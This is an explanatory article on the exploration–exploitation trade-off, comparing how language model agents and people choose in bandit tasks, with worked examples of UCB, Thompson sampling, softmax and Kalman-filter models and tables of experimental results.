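# Premature exploitation in language model agents compared with human exploration

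## Exploring, exploiting and committing too early

The exploration–exploitation trade-off arises when someone must choose repeatedly among options whose value is uncertain. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on present evidence, while exploration means choosing an option to learn from it, even though it may bring less immediate reward. For example, a doctor exploits by prescribing the treatment with the best record so far, and explores by giving the next patient a newer drug, partly to find out how well it works.

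Psychologists have long used games of this kind to study how people decide, and researchers now give the same games to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several groups report that the models settle on an option too early. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this failure premature exploitation, which they define as acting on prior knowledge before gathering sufficient information about the environment. How much information is sufficient depends on the task, and explaining how requires a little theory.

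### Bandit tasks, horizon and regret

The simplest form of the problem is the bandit task, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A player faces several machines, or arms, with unknown average payoffs and can learn about them only by playing. In the basic version in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), there are K arms and T rounds, and in each round the player picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. A player who always picks arm 1 will therefore never find out whether arm 2 is better. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that collecting good data and earning high reward become competing goals because the learner's decisions determine which rewards it observes.

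The horizon is the number of choices still to come. When it is longer, a player loses more by settling on an inferior arm and so should explore more, as Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out in *Reinforcement Learning*. People do explore more when the horizon is longer. In the experiment in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, participants with more choices ahead of them more often chose an option they knew less about over the one with the best expected payoff.

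Regret measures what imperfect choices cost. It is the reward lost by not having chosen the best option throughout:

R(T) = T × (mean payoff of the best arm) − (sum of the mean payoffs of the arms chosen in rounds 1 to T)

If the best arm has an average reward of 0.8 and a player spends ten rounds on an arm with an average reward of 0.6, the regret is 10 × 0.2 = 2. The experimenter can calculate this because they know the true averages, which the player doesn't know during the game.

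### How three standard algorithms choose

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a player partway through a game with three arms. Arm 1 has paid out in 600 of 1,000 plays, arm 2 in 400 of 1,000, and arm 3 in two of five. A greedy player, who always takes the arm with the highest estimate, will stay with arm 1 more or less forever. It is sensible to ignore arm 2 after a thousand plays, but if the game has long to run, the player should try arm 3 again, because five plays are little evidence and its true payout rate could well exceed 0.6.

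**Epsilon-greedy** makes the greedy choice most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks an arm at random. It does return to arm 3, but it randomly picks arm 2 just as often, even though arm 2 has almost no chance of being the best.

**Upper confidence bound (UCB)** adds a bonus to each arm's average and plays the arm with the highest total. In the version Slivkins gives, the bonus is √(2 log T / n), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of times the player has tried the arm. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the bonus is about 0.14 for arms 1 and 2 and 1.92 for arm 3. The totals are 0.74, 0.54 and 2.32, so UCB plays arm 3 next and keeps playing it until its bonus has shrunk enough for arm 1 to have the highest total.

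**Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true rate. Every round, it draws one rate per arm from these distributions and plays the arm with the highest draw. The chance of playing an arm therefore equals the chance, on the evidence so far, that it is the best one. For the three arms, Russo and colleagues put these chances at roughly 0.82, 0 and 0.18. William Thompson proposed the method for clinical trials in 1933.

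Purely greedy play can go wrong within the first few rounds. Suppose three arms have true rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the player starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. If the player begins with the 0.7 arm and wins twice, its estimate rises above 0.5 and further play pulls it towards 0.7, so the player may never try the two better arms. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an unlucky first sample can also push the best arm's estimate below that of a worse one, after which the player never collects the data that would correct it.

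According to *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), the guaranteed regret of UCB and Thompson sampling over T rounds with K arms grows as √(KT log T). For epsilon-greedy it grows faster, as T^(2/3), because the algorithm's random picks do not shift towards the better arms. Ignoring logarithms, a game a hundred times as long multiplies the guaranteed regret by about 10 for UCB and about 22 for epsilon-greedy.

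### Language model agents

A language model is a program that continues text. A language model agent runs this program in a loop. The model writes an action, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads before its next action. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) studies an agent that, on each turn, writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, and observes the result. Ye and colleagues write the general case as a_t ~ π(· | H_t, g), where the action a_t at step t is drawn from the policy π, here the language model, given the goal g and the history H_t of the agent's observations and actions so far.

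In such a loop the model's internal parameters, or weights, don't change. The agent learns about its options only from the in-context history, the record of earlier choices and results in its prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran bandit tasks this way in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. In every round, the prompt listed the arms chosen so far with their rewards, then asked for the next choice. UCB stores an average reward and a count for each arm, but a language model has to work out from the list, again in each round, which arm is ahead and how little evidence there is on the others. Thinking models have more room to do this because they write out reasoning before they answer.

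The weights do change in training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Ye and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. A successful attempt scores 1 and a failed one scores 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the successful ones get about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every action in an attempt according to that attempt's adjusted score.

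An exploratory step earns credit only through the outcome of the whole attempt. If an agent opens a drawer, learns something useful about the house, and then fails for an unrelated reason, the training update still makes opening the drawer less likely. Ye and colleagues argue that reward for finishing tasks gives agents little incentive to gather information for its own sake.

### Two machines

A player has two slot machines. The player knows that the first pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The second is untried, and its win rate is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

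Under that starting belief, the estimated win rate after w wins in n plays is (w + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that Kaelbling and colleagues give. The estimate for the new machine therefore starts at 1/2, then rises to 2/3 after one win or falls to 1/3 after one loss. Suppose the player tries the new machine once and then keeps whichever machine looks better. The trial yields 0.5 on average. Half the time it is a win, and the player stays with the new machine at 2/3 per play. Otherwise, the player returns to the other machine at 0.6 per play. Each later play is therefore worth ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.6, or about 0.633, on average.

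| Plays left | Known machine throughout | New machine once, then the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.20 |

The trial gives up 0.1, the difference between 0.6 and 0.5, and gains 0.033 on every later play, so it takes three further plays to break even. A player who reconsiders after every result, not just the first, does slightly better than the table shows. This makes the new machine the better choice with four plays (2.43 against 2.40), but not with three (1.78 against 1.80).

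Staying with the known machine is right with two plays left but a mistake with ten, even if the machines and the evidence are the same. Premature exploitation means settling on an option when exploring further would still be expected to increase the total reward from the remaining choices.

Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on more than the horizon. If the known machine paid 0.7, a single win would lift the estimate for the new one only to 2/3, so the player would need at least two wins in a row before switching made sense. A single trial would lower the expected payoff by 0.2 without changing the player's next choice. For an agent at work on a real task, trying an option may also use up money or time, or involve a step that nobody can undo. Prior knowledge matters too. A player who knows that this maker's machines never pay more than half the time has no reason to try one, however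 long the game. An onlooker without that information might well call the player's choice premature, because an option is still untried and many plays remain.

### What can look like premature exploitation

An agent that repeatedly chooses one option has not necessarily committed too early, since it may have been right to settle. Mehta and Datta use the term "premature commitment" only when settling early prevents useful revision, and their data show why this restriction is needed. They ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching, and measured how similar its internal states were across runs at the fourth step. Greater similarity went with more consistent behaviour but did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions that the model mostly got right and 0.932 on the 21 where it kept giving the same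 wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Perseveration is a tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its payoff. A premature exploiter stays with the known machine because 0.6 beats 0.5 and would leave if its rate fell to 0.4, whereas a perseverating player would stay. Zhang and colleagues try to separate the two with a statistical model of choice that has one term for a machine's estimated value, another for its uncertainty, and a third for having chosen it in the previous round. The separation is imperfect, because the repetition term was also positive when they fitted the model to choices made by UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy, none of which has a built-in tendency to repeat choices. These algorithms repeat themselves because the leading machine seldom changes from one round to the next.

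Bad luck can also cause high regret. Suppose the new machine's true rate is 0.8. With ten plays left, the player rightly tries it, loses (a one-in-five chance), and returns to the known machine for the remaining nine. The regret is 1.8, even though every decision was correct given the evidence. Under the uniform belief in the example, this plan abandons a better machine in 8 per cent of games. High regret in a single run is therefore weak evidence of premature exploitation, and experimenters need many runs.

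Giving up also differs from premature exploitation, because an agent that quits leaves its remaining choices unused instead of collecting reward from a favourite option. Ye and colleagues let agents explore a simulated household freely for up to 100 steps. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B stopped after 37 steps on average, and after 12 once it had been trained on tasks with reinforcement learning. The researchers treat early stopping as part of the same deficit in exploration, but a remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other.

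Agents can also explore too much. *Sophrosyne* (2026) reports that agents querying databases made up to 65 per cent more exploratory calls than the correct query required. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents searched for good candidates using noisy measurements. Three of the models tested remeasured candidates far too often, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. This resembles early commitment because the agent keeps returning to familiar options, but it is still gathering information, only about the wrong candidates.

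### Less than people, less than an algorithm, less than optimal

Claims that language models explore too little rest on different standards of comparison, and these can disagree about the same model.

Zhang and colleagues compared several models with 45 people who had played the same ten-round, two-armed task online, counting how often each player chose the arm with the best average so far. People did so in 89 per cent of rounds, Thompson sampling in 88 and UCB in 91. GPT-4o-mini, answering without written reasoning, did so in 90 per cent, so it explored less than people and more than UCB. These one-point gaps are too small to support a conclusion about the model, but they show that comparisons with people and with UCB need not agree. The researchers also estimated how quickly each player's exploration declined, on a scale where 0.5 gives the best long-run regret and anything lower means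 too much exploration. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini, which scored near 0, explored far too much, while the thinking model o3-mini, which scored above 0.5, explored too little.

Language model agents can explore much less effectively than simple algorithms. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two peers to hand a task to in each of 50 rounds. The UCB algorithm mostly found the better peer, but the language model agents fixed on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed there, in many runs with the worse one. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple explore-then-exploit strategies consistently beat the models it tested, at every budget.

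These algorithms are not always optimal, however. In the two-machine game, UCB starts by trying every arm once, however many plays remain, and Thompson sampling tries the new machine with probability 0.4, the chance that a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.6. With two plays left, an agent that stays with the familiar machine explores less than either algorithm and has a higher expected payoff. Russo and colleagues acknowledge more generally that when a player expects fewer plays than there are arms, it is better to exploit the best of the first few than to keep looking. People also had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy in a harder task that Zhang and colleagues used, which had four arms whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds.

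To call exploitation premature, researchers must show that it was less than optimal, which is the hardest part of the definition to establish. Kaelbling and colleagues explain how to compute the best policy for a bandit task by working backwards from the last play, finding the best choice for every possible record of wins and losses. The computation grows exponentially with the number of plays, and it requires an assumption about what the player believed at the start. That assumption can determine whether a choice counts as optimal. *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making* re-examined human choices that looked like too little or too much exploration when compared with a model that was given the reward structure in advance. Many of those choices made sense for someone who was still learning that structure. A language model that has only been given a few lines about the game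 may be in the same position, so researchers who call its choices premature have to state what information they assume the model had.

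## Directed and random exploration in people

In directed exploration, people favour an option because it is more uncertain. In random exploration, their choices vary without being aimed at the uncertain options. Either can lead a person to play a slot machine with a lower average payout than another, so we cannot tell from a single choice which kind of exploration produced it.

Observing many choices in an ordinary bandit game does not settle the matter either, because people mostly play the machine that has paid well. After a few rounds, the machine they know least about is usually also the one that looks worse. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) calls this a confound between an option's estimated value and its uncertainty. A player who avoids the little-known machine may dislike uncertainty or may just want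 the higher payoff. Psychologists avoid this problem by controlling what players know before they choose, or by fitting formulas that weigh value and uncertainty separately.

### The Horizon Task

Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task in 2014. Participants play a long series of short games, each with two new slot machines. Payouts range from 1 to 100 points and vary around each machine's fixed average with a standard deviation of 8. One machine has an average of 40 or 60, and the other's average differs from it by 4 to 30 points.

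Every game begins with four forced choices, in which the screen shows the player which machine to play. In equal-information games, the player tries each machine twice. In unequal-information games, the player tries one machine once and the other three times. Because the experimenters decide how often each machine is played in these trials, the player's own preferences don't determine which machine is less familiar.

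The player then makes either one or six free choices and knows from the start of the game how many. The main analyses use only the first free choice, when players in short and long games have seen the same amount of evidence and differ only in how many choices they have left. Players can use what they learn from that choice only in the long games.

*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random* measures both kinds of exploration as changes in behavior from short games to long ones. Directed exploration is the increase in how often players pick the machine they have seen only once. Random exploration is the increase in how often they pick the machine with the lower average in equal-information games, where they have the same amount of information about both machines. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that some people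 like or dislike ambiguity, and some choose erratically, regardless of game length. Subtracting the short-game rates removes both tendencies from the measures.

The two kinds of exploration also have different effects on the S-shaped curve that shows how often players choose the once-seen machine, depending on how much higher or lower its average payout is. A bonus for information shifts the curve sideways, because players can prefer the once-seen machine even when its average payout is lower. Noise flattens the curve, because the difference in payouts affects their choices less.

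Wilson and colleagues found both changes. With six choices left, their participants picked the once-seen machine half the time even when its average was 8 points lower. In the long games, 25 of the 30 people analysed had a larger information bonus and 28 chose more noisily. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found both effects again in pooled data from 1,392 people aged 10 to 74 who had played the task in several laboratories.

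### Tracking value and uncertainty

The forced choices fix what a player knows at only one moment in each game. To analyse every choice in a longer game, researchers need an estimate of what the player believes before each one. They usually compute it with a Kalman filter, a rule for revising an estimate as noisy measurements come in. For each machine the filter keeps an expected payoff Q and an uncertainty S, which is the standard deviation of the belief about the machine's true average. After a payout r, the values for the machine just played change as follows:

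κ = S² / (S² + σ²)

new Q = Q + κ(r − Q)

new S² = (1 − κ)S²

Here σ² is the variance of single payouts around the machine's average, and κ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest payout.

For example, two machines might have estimates Q of 60 and 55 and uncertainties S of 2 and 8, with σ² equal to 16. For the first machine, κ is 4/20, or 0.2, so a payout 10 points above expectation raises its estimate only from 60 to 62. For the second, κ is 64/80, or 0.8, so a payout 10 points above expectation raises its estimate from 55 to 63 and reduces its uncertainty from 8 to about 3.6. Because a single play can put the second machine ahead, it may be worth trying despite its lower estimate.

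If the machines' averages drift over time, two more steps apply to every machine between rounds:

next Q = λQ + (1 − λ)θ

next S² = λ²S² + σ_d²

Payoffs drift randomly with variance σ_d² and tend to return to the level θ, with λ setting how slowly they return. While the player leaves a machine alone, its payoff keeps drifting and no new payout corrects the estimate, so uncertainty about it grows back towards a ceiling. In a game with stable averages, λ is 1 and σ_d² is 0, so uncertainty about an unplayed machine does not change.

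### From beliefs to choices

A second formula turns these beliefs into probabilities of choice. The most common one is the softmax rule. Zhang and colleagues, who later apply it to language models as well, use a version with three parameters:

P(choose k) = exp{β[Q_k + φS_k + ρL_k]} / (the sum of the same expression over all machines)

L_k is 1 for the machine that the player chose in the previous round and 0 for the others, and its weight ρ measures perseveration, the tendency to repeat the previous choice. The inverse temperature β controls random exploration. The player chooses at random when β is zero and nearly always takes the machine with the highest total when β is high. The weight φ sets the size of the uncertainty bonus. A positive φ produces directed exploration, while a negative φ makes the player avoid uncertainty. The formula has no term for other motives, such as empowerment,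 a preference for actions that open up further possibilities.

For the two machines above, leaving perseveration out, the rule gives these results:

| Inverse temperature β | Bonus weight φ | Totals for the two machines | Chance of choosing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 60 and 55 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 62 and 63 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 60 and 55 | 44% |
| 0 | 0 | 60 and 55 | 50% |

Both a bonus and extra noise make the player try the second machine more often. But noise alone can never raise the rate above 50 per cent, because a player who ignores the payoffs picks each machine half the time. Someone who chooses the uncertain, worse-looking machine in most games must be giving it some kind of bonus, or else estimating payoffs in a way the formula misses. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose the machine they had seen only once in most of the long games where it trailed by less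 than 8 points.

Like the random picks of epsilon-greedy, noise also takes no account of how much the player still has to learn about a machine.

### Four machines with drifting payoffs

Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, had 14 people play four slot machines while in a brain scanner. Each machine's average payoff drifted independently from round to round. A machine rejected fifty rounds ago might now be the best, so players had a reason to keep exploring throughout. Afterwards, 11 of the 14 said they had sometimes tried the different machines to see which was paying most.

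The researchers fitted three rules to people's choices: epsilon-greedy, softmax, and softmax with an uncertainty bonus. Softmax described the choices much better than epsilon-greedy. When people did not choose the machine that looked best, they tended to choose another good one rather than any machine at random. Adding the uncertainty bonus did not improve the fit, because its best-fitting size was close to zero. This suggests that people explored without seeking out the machines they knew least about.

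Later work with the same kind of task came to a different conclusion. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (2020) tested 31 men and found that the formula that best described their choices included directed exploration, random exploration and perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice. The perseveration term may explain the disagreement. People are least uncertain about the machine they have just played, so a habit of repeating choices looks like a dislike of uncertainty unless the formula separates the two.

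When Zhang and colleagues refitted the data from the 31 men, the typical values were about 0.17 for β, 0.88 for φ and 5.45 for ρ. If a player with these values has just played the first machine in the worked example, the uncertainty bonus favours the second machine by 0.88 × 6, or 5.3 points, while perseveration favours the first by 5.45. The two nearly cancel, so the player has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the second machine, the same as with neither term. An analyst who fitted a bonus but no perseveration term could easily conclude that this player had no interest in uncertainty. Daw and colleagues' small sample would have made a modest bonus even harder to detect.

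Brain data support the same conclusion. In their 2006 experiment, Daw and colleagues labelled a choice exploratory whenever the player passed over the machine with the highest estimated payoff, which covered 1,515 of 4,161 choices. This label also includes slips and habit. During these choices they saw more activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, people received a short train of magnetic pulses to the right side of that region and then played the Horizon Task. The pulses, which dampen activity in the region for a while afterwards, affected directed but not random exploration. If the region serves directed exploration, some of the exploratory choices in the 2006 experiment were probably directed.

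### Relative and total uncertainty

Softmax adds a fixed amount of noise to choices, whereas Thompson sampling makes choices more variable when the player knows less, because it draws from wider distributions. In 2018 Samuel Gershman tested whether people's choices also become more variable when they know less. Each game had ten rounds and two new machines, whose averages were stable and equally likely to be gains or losses. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with 45 participants from this work.

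Gershman's rule uses three quantities. V is the difference between the two estimates, Q₁ − Q₂. Relative uncertainty, RU, is S₁ − S₂. Total uncertainty, TU, is √(S₁² + S₂²). The chance of choosing machine 1 is then

P = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, a score of 1 gives 84 and a score of −1 gives 16. This is a probit rule, and its weights have separate meanings. With w₁ the player follows estimated value, with w₂ the player leans towards the more uncertain machine, and with w₃ the player follows value less closely as total uncertainty grows.

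For the second machine in the example, V is −5, RU is +6 and TU is about 8.2. If w₃ is 1 and the other weights are 0, the rule is exactly Thompson sampling and gives that machine a 27 per cent chance of being chosen. If S were 2 for both machines, the chance would fall to 4 per cent, and if S were 8 for both, it would rise to 33 per cent. Relative uncertainty is zero in both cases, so the change comes from total uncertainty alone. In the original example, raising w₂ from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.6 to the score and lifts the chance from 27 to 50 per cent. A larger w₂ would lift it above 50 per cent, which w₃ alone could never do.

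People used both kinds of exploration. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* summarises Gershman's result as relative uncertainty driving directed exploration and total uncertainty driving random exploration. In a follow-up, *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration* (2018), Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras tested this more directly by labelling the machines. A machine marked "safe" always paid the same amount, while one marked "risky" paid varying amounts. When one machine was safe and the other risky, the choice curve of the 116 participants shifted towards the risky one. When both were risky, the curve was flatter than when both were safe. A formula with both kinds of exploration fitted the choices better than one with neither.

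The term "random exploration" means something slightly different in each of these tasks. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras use it only for variability that grows with total uncertainty, which excludes a constant level of noise. In the Horizon Task, it means variability that grows with the number of choices left. In the softmax analysis of drifting machines, it means all the variability that β captures, including carelessness. A finding that a player, human or not, shows "more random exploration" therefore means little unless the task is named.

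### Whether the randomness is hidden structure

In all these formulas, noise is whatever the other terms don't explain, so a choice can look random when its cause has been left out. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) gives the example of a diner who avoids a favourite restaurant whenever a former partner is inside. An observer who doesn't know about the former partner would think the diner's choices were random.

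Wang and Wilson had 65 people play a version of the Horizon Task in which each set of forced choices had a hidden repeat, with the same payouts, several minutes later. If the payouts on screen fully determined people's choices, they would choose the same way both times. If the variability were pure chance, someone who picks the lower-paying machine with probability p would choose differently the second time with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32 per cent for a p of 0.2. People's choices fell between these predictions. Wang and Wilson estimate that what players saw in the game accounted for about 14 per cent of the variability, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 29. This is a minimum, since their simulations indicate that the method underestimates the share. The other 86 per cent could be chance or depend on something outside the game.

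Luo and colleagues studied the question using neural networks, which can learn far more complicated patterns than a formula with three parameters. They reasoned that if the extra variability in long games had a hidden pattern, the networks would learn it, and their predictions would improve more for long games than for short ones. They trained seven types of network to predict the first free choice and tested them on new games. The table gives the average share of choices predicted correctly and compares the gap between short and long games with the gap for the standard formula.

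| What the networks learned from | Short games | Long games | Gap | Gap with the standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current game only | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Current game and who was playing | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Each person's first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| Current and earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 | 6.1 |

The second row is the most informative. Networks given the player's identity predicted both short and long games about two percentage points better than the formula did, so they captured real structure that the formula missed. But because the improvement was similar for both, the gap in accuracy between short and long games stayed about the same.

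The narrower gaps in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. In both rows, the networks did worse than the formula on short and long games. The gap shrank because they lost more accuracy on short games than on long ones. For the first-game analysis, the networks were trained on only one game per person.

The result rules out the explanation that the extra noise in long games is only a by-product of an oversimple formula. It does not show that the choices are truly random, and the paper's title is stronger than its conclusion. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, the networks could not detect causes that nobody had recorded, such as where people were looking, whether they were fidgeting or how bored they were.

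People regulate this variability, which matters more for comparisons with other agents. In the long games, their choices became more predictable as fewer choices remained. Wang and Wilson also found that the variability driven by the game and the remaining variability grew by about the same factor from short games to long ones. They suggest that people simply give less weight to payoffs when there is time to explore. Halving that weight has the same effect on choices as doubling every other influence.

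### Where people explore badly

People do not explore optimally in the Horizon Task, where the best policy contains no noise. When a player has seen two payouts from each machine, there is no reason to choose the one with the lower average, yet people choose it fairly often, and more often in long games. Wilson and colleagues also calculated the best information bonus for the task and found that people's bonus was larger, which means they explored more than was worthwhile.

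Witte and colleagues examined how much exploring was worth in the Horizon Task, the four-machine task and a version of Gershman's task in which some payoffs drifted. In their Horizon Task, trying the less familiar machine at the first free choice never changed which machine looked better, so the information was useless. With payouts from an earlier study, the same choice led to a more accurate ranking of the machines in about 9 per cent of the long games with unequal information. People had usually learned enough from the four forced plays already. In all three tasks, people also gave slightly too little weight to expected payoffs, so their choices were noisier than they should have been.

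With four drifting machines, people erred in the other direction, toward premature exploitation. Simulations showed that seeking out uncertain machines would have raised earnings considerably, but participants had a negative bonus weight, −0.41 in one session and −0.47 in another six weeks later. They avoided machines they had not played for a while. Part of this apparent avoidance may have been a habit of repeating the same choice, because Witte and colleagues' formula had no perseveration term. Either way, participants passed up exploration that would have earned them more. Even so, people outperformed the standard algorithms in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on a task of this type.

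People could avoid uncertain options for several reasons. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, argue that an unknown option offers faster learning but might be dangerous, and that people respond to both possibilities. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026) adds that someone who wants the most reward right now will often have to pass over uncertain options.

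Avoidance may even explain the classic Horizon Task result. In the long games alone, Witte and colleagues found little or no preference for the less familiar machine. People chose it more often in long games than in short ones mostly because their avoidance of it weakened. However, this version was harder than the original because players had to remember past payouts, which the screen did not show.

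### How much people differ

Averages across participants hide a good deal of variation, and the usual measures capture it poorly. Witte and colleagues retested 175 people after six weeks and measured how stable each person's standing relative to the others was, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Directed exploration scored 0.30 in the Horizon Task and 0.51 in each of the other two tasks. The weight on value was no more stable, and scored only 0.11 in the Horizon Task. A cruder measure, how often a person switched machines, was more stable, at 0.56 to 0.69.

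People who seek uncertainty in one task do not reliably seek it in another, either. Directed exploration in the Horizon Task correlated at only 0.12 and 0.17 with directed exploration in the other two tasks, whose measures correlated at 0.39 with each other. Some of this inconsistency comes from the formulas. In Gershman's rule, for example, the weights w₁ and w₃ are hard to estimate separately because an analyst can explain the same choices by raising one and lowering the other.

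Some differences between groups do seem real. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (2025) reports less random exploration in older adults. Witte and colleagues combined the three tasks and found that people with better working memory followed payoffs more closely and, to a smaller degree, sought out uncertainty more. The evidence on mental health is less settled. Zhang and colleagues cite studies that link depression to less directed exploration, and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and schizophrenia to more random exploration, but Witte and colleagues found no significant connection between exploration and symptoms of anxiety or depression.

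The human average also depends on whom the researchers exclude. Wang and Wilson excluded 15 of their 80 participants because they did not pick the better machine reliably more often than chance on the last choice of the long games. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras excluded five of 121 for choosing the better machine less than 55 per cent of the time, while Luo and colleagues kept everyone. Wang and Wilson's main results did not change when they included everyone, but exclusions can bias a comparison with language models. If researchers remove the people who never found the better machine but keep every run in which a model failed to find it, they will make people look like better explorers than they are.

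## Language models in bandit experiments designed for people

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, turned the Horizon Task into text and gave it to the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Over the whole experiment, GPT-3 had lower regret than people (2.72 versus 3.24 points per choice). Its advantage came from the start of the long games, and people had caught up by the last choice.

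GPT-3 showed no sign of directed exploration. It did not choose the less familiar machine more often with six choices left than with one, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. It strongly preferred the machine it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz suspect that this preference comes partly from training, because a model trained to predict the next word tends to repeat recent phrases, here the machines' names. GPT-3's choices were also no noisier in long games than in short ones. The researchers had set the model to give the same answer to the same prompt, so any apparent noise came from details of the prompt rather than chance.

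GPT-3 could earn more than people in the Horizon Task while exploring less because the task's forced plays leave little to gain from further exploration. The task can therefore show that a model explores differently from people, but it is a poor test of whether the model commits to an option too early.

### Six models and two groups of people

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper has since appeared in the *INFORMS Journal on Data Science*, added a four-machine game with drifting payoffs, in which exploration matters more. They compared six models with people who had played either this game or Gershman's two-machine game. The two-machine group was 45 people who played online for a flat $1.50. The four-machine group was 31 men, mostly students, who played in a laboratory and earned 5 cents for every 100 points.

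GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 normally answer without written reasoning. The researchers ran each of them twice, once telling it to answer with only a number and once allowing it to write out its reasoning. The other three were thinking models. The researchers ran o3-mini at low and high thinking settings and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off and on, but DeepSeek-R1 has no such control. Each version played 300 of the two-machine games and 15 of the four-machine games.

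The *Online Appendix for “Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans”* dates the main runs to between March and August 2025. The GPT-4o-mini version was from July 2024 and the o3-mini version from January 2025, so both were about two years old by December 2026. The results are for small or mid-priced models of that period and may not hold for current ones.

People and models also played under different conditions. People saw each payout as it came, whereas the models received the complete list of past choices and payouts before every decision. The prompt also included the line "You are a real human agent playing with two slot machines". The experiment did not test whether the models would play differently without this instruction to act as a person.

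### Two stable machines

In the two-machine game, each machine's average comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Single payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 3. The two averages usually differ by much more than this noise, so playing each machine once identifies the better one in about 90 per cent of games.

However, trying both machines is not always worthwhile. Suppose a player has nine rounds left and knows that the first machine yields 15 points on average. The untried machine yields 0 on average, so testing it gives up 15 points, while the chance that it turns out better is worth at most about 2 points over the remaining eight rounds. Staying with the first machine is therefore not premature. If the first machine yields only 5, the test gives up 5 points and is worth about 14, so staying would be premature.

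The first two columns of figures in the table below are results from Zhang and colleagues. The last two are predictions from the softmax rule in the previous section, using their fitted values for each group. In one prediction, both machines are equally familiar, and the player ignores which one it played last. In the other prediction, the player has played only one of the machines, and only once.

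| Player | Chose the best-looking machine | Regret over ten rounds | Chance of choosing a familiar machine that looks 5 points worse | Chance of trying an unplayed machine that looks 5 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 11.3 | 10% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 13.5 | 26% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking aloud | 92% | 12.7 | 19% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 11.0 | 21% | 14% |
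| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking aloud | 91% | 15.7 | 18% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 10.9 | 21% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking aloud | 90% | 16.6 | 17% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 84% | 19.7 | 32% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 91% | 15.7 | 10% | 75% |
| o3-mini, low thinking | 96% | 11.9 | 13% | 45% |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 95% | 14.1 | 11% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 14.0 | 5% | over 99% |

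People and models had similar exploitation rates. Every model version except Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off chose the best-looking machine slightly more often than people did, and most versions were within three percentage points of the human rate.

The differences are much larger in the last two columns. When answering with only a number, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were noisier than people, choosing the worse of two familiar machines at least twice as often. Yet when the worse-looking machine was one they had never played, they tried it only 13 to 18 per cent of the time, while people tried it 65 per cent. A model can therefore be noisier than people and still explore uncertain options less, because its noise is spread over all the options, including those that earlier plays have shown to be worse.

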